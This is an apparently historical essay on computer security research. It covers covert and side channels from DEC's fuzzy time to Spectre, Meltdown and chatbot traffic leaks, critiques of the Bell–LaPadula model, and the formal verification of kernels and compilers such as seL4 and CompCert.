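The most ambitious countermeasure came from Digital Equipment Corporation, which was building a security kernel for its VAX computers. A VAX could have several processors connected to one memory by a shared set of wires, the bus. A program on one processor could send a 1 by spending a thousandth of a second flooding the bus with requests, or a 0 by staying quiet for that long. A program on another processor could read the bits by timing its own requests, which slowed down when the bus was flooded. This carried 1,000 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

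The receiver needs a clock to notice the slowdown. Hu, an engineer at Digital, developed a set of techniques called fuzzy time to make every available clock unreliable. A program can also judge time by when a disk finishes a job or when data arrives from a device, so removing the official clock would not have been enough. Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that the kernel held back all such events and delivered them together at its next tick. The ticks came at random intervals, averaging 20 milliseconds, and the kernel rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second.

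The receiver could now take only about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Each processor also had its own random ticks, so the sender could not predict when a reading would begin or end. Digital reported that the channel now carried less than 10 bits per second and that the changes used 5 to 6 percent of processor time.

That figure came from an attack that Digital's engineers wrote and timed. Gray pointed out that this proves the channel can carry at least that much, but doesn't show how much a cleverer attacker could send. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, calculated that roughly 50 bits per second could still get through. At that rate the key would leak in 5 seconds, or in 26 seconds at Digital's 10 bits per second. Fuzzy time hindered the theft of a large file but did little to protect a key. It also ruled out programs that need accurate time, and Digital cancelled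 the kernel before customers could rely on it.

### Who were the victims?

Critics have called this work an obsession with a threat that had no real victims, and for the period they are largely right. To use a covert channel, a spy had to plant a Trojan horse among the secrets, run a second program to receive the signals, and avoid notice. On systems with only discretionary access control, where users set the rules for their own files, the Trojan horse could simply copy the secrets to a file the spy was allowed to read. The National Computer Security Center itself considered covert channels irrelevant to such systems. Nearly everybody used systems of this kind, so closing covert channels would not have protected them.

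Millen says that the question of whether anyone had used a covert channel in earnest was so sensitive that it went unanswered for years. Then Bob Morris, the centre's former chief scientist, answered "Yes" at a workshop. Morris was in a position to know, but he didn't say how often covert channels had been used or how much damage they had done.

The better defence of the research is that the same physical effects also leak secrets when nobody is trying to send them. Unlike a covert channel, where the sender cooperates with the receiver, a side channel leaks information from an honest program unintentionally, for example through how long the program takes to run.

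In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that such timings could reveal an encryption key. Software for the RSA encryption system commonly goes through the secret key one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. That multiplication takes longer for some messages than for others. An attacker who knows the messages can work out which ones should be slow if the next bit is 1, then check whether they were. If so, the bit is probably 1, and the attacker moves on to the next. As a defence, Kocher proposed mixing a random number into each message before the calculation and removing its effect afterwards. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a key from a web server over a local network, and the makers of OpenSSL, the server's encryption software, turned this defence on by default.

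Cloud computing then brought back the 1967 problem of strangers' programs sharing one machine. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) revived fuzzy time to stop one cloud customer from spying on another through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers had warned about processors well before then. According to the 1993 guide, programs could signal through shared hardware even if each processor had its own cache, and little practical work had been done on analysing hardware. In 1995 Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell examined Intel's 80x86 processors and argued that people scrutinised hardware protections far less than software ones, and that this was getting harder to justify as chips became more complex. These warnings suggested where to look, but they did not describe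 the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which several teams, one of them including Kocher, announced in January 2018.

Both exploit speculative execution. Fetching data from main memory is slow, so a processor guesses what the program will do next and starts doing it. If the guess is wrong, it throws away the results. One version of Spectre works like this:

1. The attacker finds a piece of the victim's code that takes a position in a list, checks that the position is inside the list, reads the number there, and uses that number to choose an entry from a second table. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
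2. The attacker clears the second table and the length of the list from the cache.
3. The attacker supplies a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. Say the byte is 83. While the processor waits for the length of the list, it guesses that the position is valid, reads 83, and fetches entry 83 of the table into the cache.
4. The length arrives. The processor sees its mistake and discards the results, but leaves entry 83 in the cache.
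5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 is much faster than the others, so the secret byte is 83.

The covert channel runs from step 3 to step 5. The sender is the victim's own code, which the attacker causes to fetch an entry that depends on the secret. The receiver is the attacker, who uses a clock to detect which entry was fetched. In Meltdown, the attacker's program is both sender and receiver. It reads the operating system's memory during the short interval before the processor blocks the access, and sends what it found to itself through the cache. In both cases, speculation lets the attacker reach the secret, but without the covert channel the processor would have discarded the secret before the attacker could learn it.

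Browser makers responded within days by making the clocks available to web pages less precise, the same technique as fuzzy time. They treated this as a stopgap, since a web page can build its own clock in other ways. Chrome's developers relied more on putting different sites in separate processes. In 2021 Linux added a setting that lets programs run on one processor core at the same time only if they trust each other. The 1993 guide had recommended much the same for programs at different security levels.

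A more thorough approach is "time protection", which Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser proposed in 2019 and built into a version of seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. Operating systems already stop programs from reading each other's memory, and Ge and colleagues wanted them to stop programs from affecting each other's timing too. Their system gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache. When a core switches between groups, the system clears that core's private caches and predictors. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which could itself be a signal, so the system waits until a fixed total time has passed. Some channels survived because software could not clear everything on existing processors.

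### Still leaking in 2025

New processor attacks keep appearing. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a cloud customer's virtual machine reads memory from the software that hosts it. It affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to then and some older Intel processors. On one AMD model it leaked 32 bytes per second, enough to read a 256-bit key in one second, although the attacker first needed several minutes to find the key.

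Chatbots have a version of the problem that doesn't require a shared computer. They usually send a reply in small pieces as they write it, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the pieces. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses these patterns to guess what a conversation is about. They looked for questions about money laundering among 10,000 times as many unrelated ones. For many of the 28 models they tested, they found 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. Several providers began adding random padding to their replies. The researchers found that this and two other defences weakened the attack but did not stop it, much as designers had found with covert channels forty years earlier.

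### How many breaches?

No publicly confirmed breach has involved Spectre or Meltdown, and apart from Morris's "Yes" there is little sign that anyone has used the older covert channels between programs. Timing attacks have had some real use on a small scale. In 2007 hobbyists measured how long Microsoft's Xbox 360 took to reject a forged code, worked out the right one byte by byte, and used it to install an older version of the console's software that they could break into.

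The lack of cases is weak evidence, because reading a cache leaves almost no trace in a computer's logs. But intruders also have easier options. Lampson's list included one of these, hiding data in something a program was allowed to send, such as the customer's bill. The malware in SolarWinds' Orion software did this in 2020, encoding the names of its victims' networks in ordinary requests for internet addresses. Hiding stolen data in permitted traffic is now routine, and slowing down covert channels does nothing to prevent it.

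## Did their mathematical definition of security fit real use?

A signal between programs counted as a covert channel only if the Bell–LaPadula model did not cover it. The model also left out other things, including much of what a bank wants from a secure computer. But it was precise enough for critics to show exactly where it was wrong, and one of its rules protected against Trojan horses without anyone having to find them.

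David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked at MITRE with Air Force funding. In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), they drew on general systems theory to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. They revised their model over the next three years, and in the introduction to their 1976 report they credited Lampson with the idea of describing access in terms of subjects, objects and a table of permissions.

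### Subjects, objects and levels

A subject is a user or a program running for a user. An object is a file or anything else that holds data. Every object has a classification, and every subject has a clearance and a current level. The current level can be lower than the clearance but not higher, so someone with a Top Secret clearance can log in to do Confidential work.

A level has two parts, a rank such as Secret and a set of compartments such as nuclear weapons. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Secret with the nuclear compartment dominates plain Confidential, but neither it nor plain Top Secret dominates the other.

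A subject can open an object in four ways: to read it, to execute it, to append to it (add data without seeing what is there), or to write to it, which in this model means both seeing and changing it. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, sets out the three conditions that make a state of the system secure:

1. **Simple security property.** If a subject has an object open to read or write, the subject's clearance dominates the object's classification.
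2. **\*-property** (pronounced "star property"). The subject's current level dominates the classification of anything it is reading, equals that of anything it is writing to, and is dominated by that of anything it is appending to.
3. **Discretionary security property.** The table of permissions also allows the access.

The first condition forbids reading up, and the second also forbids writing down. The Basic Security Theorem extends these conditions from one moment to the whole life of the system. A system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and every step obeys two rules. The step must not open anything in a way that breaks one of the three conditions, and it must close anything that it has made improper to keep open, for instance by raising a file's classification.

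### Why programs must not write down

The rule against reading up came directly from the handling of paper documents. Paper needed no formal rule against writing down, because the armed forces trusted a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified folder. But a computer user relies on programs that other people wrote, and the user's clearance is no evidence that those people can be trusted.

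Suppose a Top Secret analyst formats reports with a program written by a colleague who has only a Confidential clearance. The program runs with the analyst's rights, so it can open a Top Secret report. While formatting the report, it also copies the text into a Confidential file, which the colleague then opens. Neither person has read a file above their clearance, since the analyst was cleared for the report and the colleague was cleared for the copy.

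Under the \*-property, the program has the analyst's current level. At Top Secret, it can read the report but can't write to a Confidential file. At Confidential, it can write to the file but can't read the report. These limits apply whether or not the program is malicious, and however well its author disguised it. MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that the alternative, continually checking every program for Trojan horses, would have been daunting. The \*-property was the best idea in the model, although it left the covert channels open.

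### Files that nobody could open

People had trouble with rules of this kind before Bell and LaPadula wrote theirs down. ADEPT-50, an operating system for classified work from the late 1960s, raised a file's classification instead of blocking users from writing to a lower level. Under this rule, known as the high-water mark, a file that a user created or changed took on a level high enough to cover everything the user had opened in that session.

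In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls how this worked at a Pentagon command centre during the Vietnam War. He had written the mathematical version of ADEPT-50's rules, and he flew in from California every week to help the centre convert its databases. The staff found the high-water mark confusing and frustrating. Their worst problem was that they would create or edit a file, close it, and then be unable to open it again. Access to the file also shrank to the people who could open every other file from the session, which was soon only one person. The system protected secrets correctly by its own rules, but it also classified a lot of material that wasn't secret and kept colleagues from sharing their work.

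The \*-property avoided this creeping reclassification, but it got in the way of ordinary services. A print spooler, for example, collects files from all users and queues them for the printers. It has to read Top Secret files, so it has to run at Top Secret. It then can't write to the queues for the Secret and unclassified printers, because that would be writing down. Designers could have built a separate spooler for every level, but they chose to exempt the spooler from the \*-property and rely on it not to mix up the levels. Bell and LaPadula called such exempt programs trusted subjects, and introduced them after MITRE ran into this sort of difficulty with its demonstration kernel.

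Backup programs and network connections needed exemptions too. A mistake in any of them can leak secrets, so someone has to examine each one as carefully as the kernel. SCOMP, Honeywell's secure system, had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and about 10,000 more in the trusted software outside it.

Lipner thinks the exceptions undermined the model, because systems needed them to be usable but were unsound with them. I think this is too strong for print spoolers and backups, because examining a few known programs is much easier than examining every program that anyone might run. His criticism applies better when most of a system's work requires exceptions, as in the Navy's Military Message Experiment. According to Lipner, the experiment showed that a message system based on the model was almost unusable, and hard to use securely.

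The model gives each object a single level, but a Secret message often contains unclassified paragraphs. An officer who wants to quote one of them in an unclassified reply has to read from a Secret object and write to an unclassified one, as a Trojan horse would. In 1984 Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory published a model designed for messages. It treated a message as a container whose parts could have their own classifications, and it had rules for particular jobs, such as a rule on who may release a message.

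### System Z

McLean also thought people were putting too much faith in the Basic Security Theorem. In 1979 Schell had told an Air Force audience that a kernel design that followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered. In 1985 McLean reversed the \*-property so that a program could write secrets into unclassified files, "e. g., the Washington Post". He then proved the Basic Security Theorem for the reversed rule.

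He could do this because the theorem hardly depends on what "secure" means. If a system starts in a good state, and no step leads from a good state to a bad one, it will always be in a good state, however "good" is defined. McLean complained that researchers now expected every new model to come with its own version of the theorem, and that proving it wasted their time.

McLean's next example, in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), kept Bell and LaPadula's own definition. He described System Z, which has only one operation. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, it lowers every user and file to the lowest level, adds the permission to the table, and grants the request. Everybody can then read everything, but all three conditions hold at every moment because nobody can read up or write down when there is only one level.

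Some people answered "Who cares?" Others said the model assumed tranquility, the principle that an object's classification does not change while the object is in use. McLean replied that the 1976 report never mentioned this principle, and that one of the report's rules for Multics violated it.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that McLean had misread the model's purpose. He described it as a simplified picture to help designers think, like Newton's account of the planets. It covered three desirable properties and did not claim to cover all of security. An early version had included tranquility, and a designer who wanted it could put it back. Bell also argued that System Z's step might be exactly what a customer needed. For example, soldiers observing the enemy from a forward position might carry a computer with secret files. If they were about to be captured,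 the computer would overwrite all its files and then mark everything unclassified.

Bell was right that a useful model can leave things out, and that a complete ban on lowering classifications would be impractical. But his example supports McLean's case more than his own. Bell acknowledged that the model would show only the change of labels, not the overwriting. The model therefore can't distinguish a computer that destroys its secrets from one that gives them to the enemy. In Bell's story, the designer finds out when a colleague notices the odd step and asks whether she meant it. That is a sensible way to use a model, but it doesn't make a design secure against attacks nobody has thought of.

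McLean suggested defining which changes of state are secure, as well as which states are. A system could then lower a file's classification only under stated conditions.

### A question with no general answer

The third of Bell and LaPadula's conditions relied on a table of permissions, and in most systems users can change the table. For example, one user lets another read a file, the second passes the permission on, and a third creates a new file and shares that. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a computer could use the starting table and the rules for changing it to work out in advance if a certain permission could ever appear in a place in the table where it wasn't before. They called this the safety problem.

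Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can solve the safety problem for every possible system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape divided into squares. They showed how to write rules that make a table of permissions imitate the machine. The entries record what is on the tape, and creating a new subject adds another square. The rules give out the forbidden permission if and only if the machine stops. A program that could always solve the safety problem could therefore always tell whether a Turing machine will stop, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

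This rules out a single method that works for all systems, but somebody can still prove that a particular system is safe. General methods also exist for some families of systems. If users can't create new subjects or objects, for example, there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program can check them all, though this may take far too long. The same paper gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one elementary change to the table.

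Mandatory rules also remove the need to predict what users will do to the table, as long as the levels stay fixed. A Confidential user then can't read a Top Secret file, however the table changes. This was a good reason to want mandatory access control, but it also made System Z worrying, because the levels there don't stay fixed.

### Accurate records and working computers

Bell and LaPadula's three conditions all govern who can see or change what, and the mandatory ones protect only secrecy. The model's levels let a Confidential user append to a Top Secret file without being able to read it, so only the table of permissions could stop that user from filling an intelligence file with useless data.

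Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, dealt with this in the mid-1970s by reversing the rules. He gave programs and data integrity levels, according to how far people could rely on them. In the strict version of his model, a program may not write to data with a higher level than its own, which stops an unreliable program from damaging good data. It also may not read data with a lower level, which stops a reliable program from acting on bad data. The second rule is hard to follow in practice, since even a very reliable program usually has to read what its users type.

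Businesses cared more about integrity than the armed forces did, but they didn't think of it in levels. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described what businesses wanted instead. Companies worry that a clerk who is allowed to use the accounts will steal through them, and giving the clerk a higher or lower clearance doesn't prevent that.

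Accountants had long guarded against fraud and error in two ways. One was to let people change the books only through set procedures, such as double-entry bookkeeping, where every payment appears in two places that must agree. The other was to split a job between people. One clerk orders the goods, another records their arrival, and a third pays the bill if the order, the delivery and the invoice match. Clark and Wilson turned these into rules for computers. Users can change the accounts only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data. Somebody must also check that each program leaves the books in order and that nobody can carry out a whole purchase alone.

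Bell and LaPadula's definition also left out availability, meaning that people can use the computer and its data when they need them. A computer that refuses every request from the moment it starts up satisfies the definition. So does one on which ransomware encrypts every file at the victim's security level, provided the victim has permission to change those files.

Bell and LaPadula do not deserve all the blame for this. The Air Force had asked them about secrets, and their 1976 report listed matters that the model did not cover. The mistake was to treat their answer as a definition of security for everyone.

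### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed a different definition of secrecy in 1982, which they called noninterference. It leaves out files and labels and asks only what people can observe. Take any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and note what the Confidential users see. Then delete every command that came from a Secret user and run the rest again. The Confidential users should see exactly the same thing. If *w* is the sequence of commands, the condition is that, for every *w*,

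view(*w*) = view(*w* without the Secret users' commands),

where "view" is everything the Confidential users see.

System Z fails this test because Confidential users can see what Secret users have typed. MITRE's demonstration kernel also fails, because its disk quota can be used as a covert channel. The earlier model needed a separate search for covert channels, whereas the definition of noninterference includes them. It covers timing channels, however, only if the description of the system includes time. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the first real system to use noninterference was Honeywell's LOCK, which put the reference monitor in separate hardware.

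The new definition was even stricter than the old one, and critics complained that it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness. An encryption device, for instance, takes in a secret message and sends a scrambled version down a public line. The scrambled version depends on the secret message, so the device fails the test, even though the public can't read the message. Designers again needed exceptions and had to decide which ones were safe.

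### Mandatory controls on phones

Lipner writes that by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. In 2015, he counted these controls and the formal models behind them among the "blind alleys" into which the Orange Book had led researchers. He mentioned Red Hat's version of Linux as one of the few products that still had the controls, and thought few people used them.

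He underestimated how many people used them. Red Hat's controls come from SELinux, a set of mandatory controls that the NSA released for Linux in 2000. Red Hat had enabled SELinux by default since 2005, although many administrators turned it off. More importantly, Android had enforced it across the whole system since version 5.0, released in late 2014. In 2021 Google counted more than three billion active Android devices.

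SELinux mostly works without ranks. It gives every running program a domain and every file or device a type, and a policy lists what each domain may do to each type. The system refuses anything not on the list, even to a program running as root. If an attacker takes over the program that decodes videos, that program still can't open a banking app's files unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the kernel. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed this scheme at Honeywell in 1985, in the work that led to LOCK, as a practical alternative to levels like Biba's. Android does use compartments from the military model to help keep newer apps out of each other's files, but it puts everything at one rank.

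Other products also use mandatory controls. Apple based its sandbox, which confines each iPhone app, on a framework for such controls that researchers developed for the FreeBSD operating system, partly with Defense Department money. Since 2007 Windows has given programs integrity levels and stopped them from writing to anything at a higher level, which is half of Biba's model. Google's Chrome browser uses those levels on Windows as one of several ways to confine the code that handles web pages.

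Rules that users and their programs can't override have done very well, but the military version of them failed. I think this is mainly because military systems left the work to users, who had to choose a level, label their documents and cope when the computer blocked a reply to a message. On a phone, the manufacturer writes the policy once, and most owners never learn that it exists.

The drawback of phone sandboxes is that they control what an app can reach, but usually not what it does with the data afterwards. If someone lets a game read their contacts and the game can use the internet, it can send the contacts to its maker. Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down would have stopped that if the phone had treated the contacts as secret and the internet as unclassified. The rule would also have stopped the owner's email app from looking up an address.

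## Did proving software secure turn out to be worth it?

The mandatory controls on a phone only work if the kernel that enforces them has no serious mistakes. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can try every possible input. From 1973 the US military paid for attempts at formal verification, proving mathematically that a design or program meets a precise specification. They produced very few finished proofs of real software. The first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel came in 2009, and verified code now runs in web browsers and cloud data centres.

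### A loop that cannot overflow

The 1973 version of su, which gave root's powers to anyone who typed the right overlong password, makes a good small example. It has to copy what the user types into an area of 100 bytes, numbered 0 to 99. Suppose the specification is that the program never writes outside those bytes. Here is a corrected version of the loop:

```
i = 0
while i < 100 and the user has typed another character:
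    buffer[i] = that character
    i = i + 1
```

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ 100.

1. At the start i is 0, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose it is true and the loop runs again. The computer has just checked that i < 100, so i is between 0 and 99 and the character goes inside the buffer.
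3. Then i goes up by one, to somewhere between 1 and 100, so the invariant is still true at the top of the loop.

Steps 2 and 3 apply on every pass through the loop, so the program never writes outside the buffer, however much the user types. The original loop had a bug because it did not check that i < 100. A proof of that version fails at step 2, since i might be 100.

But the specification is too weak, because a program that ignored everything the user typed would also meet it. A better one would also require the buffer to end up holding the first 100 characters. Even that wouldn't cover whether su lets the right people in.

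The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the loop correctly, that the processor adds correctly, and that nothing else changes i in the meantime. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), Walker, who was then directing the Defense Department's work on computer security, listed the layers that security depends on, from the security policy down to the physics of the chips, and estimated the risk at each. He rated the specification and the program as high risks, the compiler as moderate and device physics as very low. No one could yet verify a compiler.

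That was a sensible ranking in 1980, but the lower layers did not stay safe. In 2014 researchers described Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring cells, which may belong to someone else. Others soon used it to take over computers. A proof about a kernel's code does not protect against Rowhammer or Meltdown.

### A 400-page specification

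In 1973, SRI began the most ambitious early project, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which covered a whole operating system and the hardware underneath. *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) described a method that started from formal requirements and a formal specification of every module. The design had 17 layers, each built from the ones below. The bottom layer consisted of capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and list what the holder may do with it.

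The full PSOS specification ran to 400 pages. By 1980 the team had proved only a few simple examples, and its final report suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system". *PSOS Revisited*, a retrospective by Neumann and Feiertag, says that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) took on a smaller project, a kernel for running Unix securely, and worked on proofs of the program itself. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the group had verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel when it stopped, and believed it could have finished with enough money. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), a paper about a later kernel, puts the figure at 20 percent of the proofs after five person-years. The two estimates may measure different things. The UCLA system was also up to ten times slower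 than ordinary Unix. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the simplifications that made verification possible, while the UCLA group attributed it to its compiler and the time taken to switch between programs. The group did find significant security errors just by writing the specification.

Donald Good's team at the University of Texas did complete one early project, using its verification tool, Gypsy, on the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of over 4,000 lines. Highly trained specialists managed perhaps two to six verified lines per working day, and there were fewer than 200 of them worldwide. At that rate, one specialist would take between 8 and 23 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines.

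The Defense Department tried to use the new methods on a real network, Autodin II, which was to carry data of several classifications. In late 1976 it chose a team led by Western Union that proposed a security kernel and formal verification. A rival team had proposed adding encryption to something like the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. The department had not properly defined "kernel" in its request for proposals or explained what verification would involve, and there was a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The network eventually passed its security certification, but it was two and a half years late, and officials had doubts about its cost and whether it would survive an attack. In 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to the encrypted alternative.

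The System Development Corporation, which worked on Autodin II, later described what had gone wrong with the proofs. It first gave formal specifications to ordinary programmers, who could not understand them. Then it hired mathematicians, who worked separately from the programmers. The specification and the program were in "a race to finish, and code won". The programmers departed from the design, and the mathematicians worked out the specification from the finished code. Programmers can't learn much from a proof about such a specification, since the specification describes decisions they have already made.

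### Was half a proof worth having?

Proving a system secure takes a design proof, which shows that the specification satisfies a security model such as Bell and LaPadula's, and a code proof, which shows that the program satisfies the specification. In 1979 G. H. Nibaldi of MITRE proposed a scale for rating systems. Its third-highest level required a design proof, the second-highest added a proof of the source code, and the highest extended the analysis to the compiled program. The Orange Book required only a design proof, even for its highest class, A1, because code proofs for a whole kernel looked impractical. People expected an A2 class with code proofs to follow, but the Department of Defense never added one.

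Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, whose theorem prover SRI had used on its early projects, argued in 1985 that verifying a program's design was no reason to trust the program, especially if one team wrote the code while another wrote the specifications. They called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof".

Peter Neumann, who led PSOS, thought it was sensible to start with design proofs. He argued that a code proof is useless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead. He saw proof mainly as a way to find flaws, and he expected to find the most important ones in the design.

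Experience with design proofs was mixed. SRI also tried to prove the interface of KSOS, another secure version of Unix, secure, and a 1985 message reproduced in *Unix (In)Security* calls the exercise "interesting but not too useful in practice". *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) gives figures for LOCK, Honeywell's system with a separate security processor. LOCK's developers spent 37,581 hours on formal specifications and proofs, which added 58 percent to the cost of the security-critical software. This work found 68 percent of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. The developers had also wanted to write formal specifications of the code, but these became too complex for Gypsy.

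The company that took over LOCK then turned it into a guard for email between networks of different classifications. Formal methods could have detected only 14 percent of the flaws found in that project. The model covered secrecy but not performance or availability, so the proofs could not reveal faults in either. Design proof was therefore effective on the part of the system it covered, but that was a small part of what the customers needed.

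### The seL4 proof

In 1987 William Bevier, working at the University of Texas with Boyer and Moore's prover, finished the first proof of a complete kernel's code. The kernel, KIT, was a toy with 320 instructions for an imaginary computer. The first such proof for a practical kernel came in 2009, when Klein and colleagues in Sydney announced that they had verified seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor).

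The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each of the kernel's services does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is what runs. The team proved that each lower level refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the upper level doesn't allow. It follows that the C program never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow.

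To prove this, the team defined a relation R that matches states of the program with states of the specification. It then showed that, for every step the program can take,

if R(σ, s) holds and the program goes from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

The proof uses the same kind of argument as the one about the loop. The program and the specification start in matching states, and every step preserves the match. The model lets users' programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious ones. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no user can take it over with a buffer overflow or a bad address. The proof would have failed if the kernel had been missing an address check, the flaw that the Anderson panel had thought almost inevitable on a large system.

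The theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the group that produced seL4, says the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and left out the other 1,200, which start the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. No person could check that reliably, so a program called Isabelle checked every step.

The 2009 result also helps settle the argument about design proofs. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The programmers had worked from a detailed design that the team had already verified, so Boyer and Moore were right that a verified design does not make a program trustworthy. But NICTA (2009), the research centre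 that employed the team, counted 460 bugs in total, about 300 of them in the design and the specification, so Neumann was also right that the design was the place to start.

He was also partly right that it is hard to keep a proof up to date as a system changes. When the team added a simple new service, which took a day to design and program, repairing the proof took less than a week of one person's time. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but also affected assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a year of work. That much work is tolerable for a small kernel that seldom changes, but not for most commercial software.

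The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, each person verified fewer than two lines a day, or about three if the reusable work is left out. Gypsy's users had managed two to six lines a day around thirty years earlier. The rate had not improved, but people could now verify a fast kernel written in C, including the kinds of pointers and shared data that the UCLA group had been unable to handle.

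NICTA put the cost of the proof at $6 million, or about $690 per line, and compared it with $87 million for a conventional high-level security evaluation. The $87 million is an estimate, based on a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for 8,700 lines. Ordinary development is a fairer comparison. Klein and colleagues estimated that writing such a kernel with no assurance would take four person-years, and that writing and verifying another one would take eight now that they knew how.

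The team then removed some of the assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces access control and satisfies a version of noninterference, the 1982 definition of secrecy, though this version leaves out timing channels.

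### Helicopters, compilers and browsers

In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called HACMS to see whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, a professional attack team easily took over one of the test vehicles, a small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software using seL4 and programming languages that rule out memory errors. The attackers had six weeks and the source code for their second attempt, but could not get in.

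Boeing did the same with Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The attackers started with full control of the part of its computer that ran the camera, as if they had already broken in, but failed to reach the flight controls from there. A failed attack doesn't prove a system secure, but no tiger team known to the Anderson panel had ever failed, so this was at least a new result. Boeing's engineers had not verified all of the helicopter's software either. They ran it on a verified kernel that kept its parts separate, which is close to what the panel recommended.

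A verified compiler has also held up well. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, developed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah published a study in which they compiled random programs with several compilers and checked whether the results behaved differently. They found more than 325 bugs, including many in the two most popular free compilers. They also found a few mistakes in the parts of CompCert that Leroy had not verified, but they could not find any wrongly compiled code in the verified parts after about six years of processor time.

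Most people who use verified software do so without knowing it, in their web browser. Firefox began using verified encryption code in 2017, and Chrome soon followed. Encryption suits verification unusually well because the programs are short, the specification is a mathematical formula that may not change for decades, and a rare arithmetic mistake can expose a key. Programmers used to make encryption fast by writing intricate code by hand and hoping that tests would catch the errors. The team behind Chrome's code instead wrote a program that generates fast arithmetic code together with a proof that it is correct.

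Cloud companies have a different reason to pay for verification. Amazon's cloud division decides about a billion times per second whether to allow a customer's request, so even a very rare mistake would affect many people. Its engineers reported in 2024 that they had spent four years replacing the program that makes these decisions with a verified one. Before relying on the new program, they also compared its answers with the old one's on about a quadrillion real requests. The new program was three times as fast, because the proof let them make optimisations that would otherwise have been too risky.

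In December 2025 Amazon announced a small verified program that keeps its customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. Its engineers wrote the proofs in Isabelle, as the seL4 team had. Few products are closer to what the Air Force wanted in 1972, although Amazon's program separates companies rather than users with different security clearances.

### Flaws in verified software

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to stay in agreement. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could make a tool accept an incorrect program. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. They found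 none in the verified protocols, where bugs in such systems are usually hardest to find.

As with CompCert, the proofs in these cases did what they were supposed to do, and the bugs were in what the proofs assumed. A more recent case is libcrux, an encryption library whose makers advertise its formal verification. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda found that it produced wrong results on some ARM processors. The mistake was in unverified code that stood in for an instruction those processors lacked.

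Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in each system by searching only a small part of it, and developers can test that part thoroughly. Verification therefore does more than move bugs elsewhere. The danger is that people take "verified" to describe the whole product and test it less.

### Proofs written by AI

The cost of proofs and the shortage of people who can write them may soon matter much less. Developers can use an AI system to write proofs without trusting it, because a proof checker rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it.

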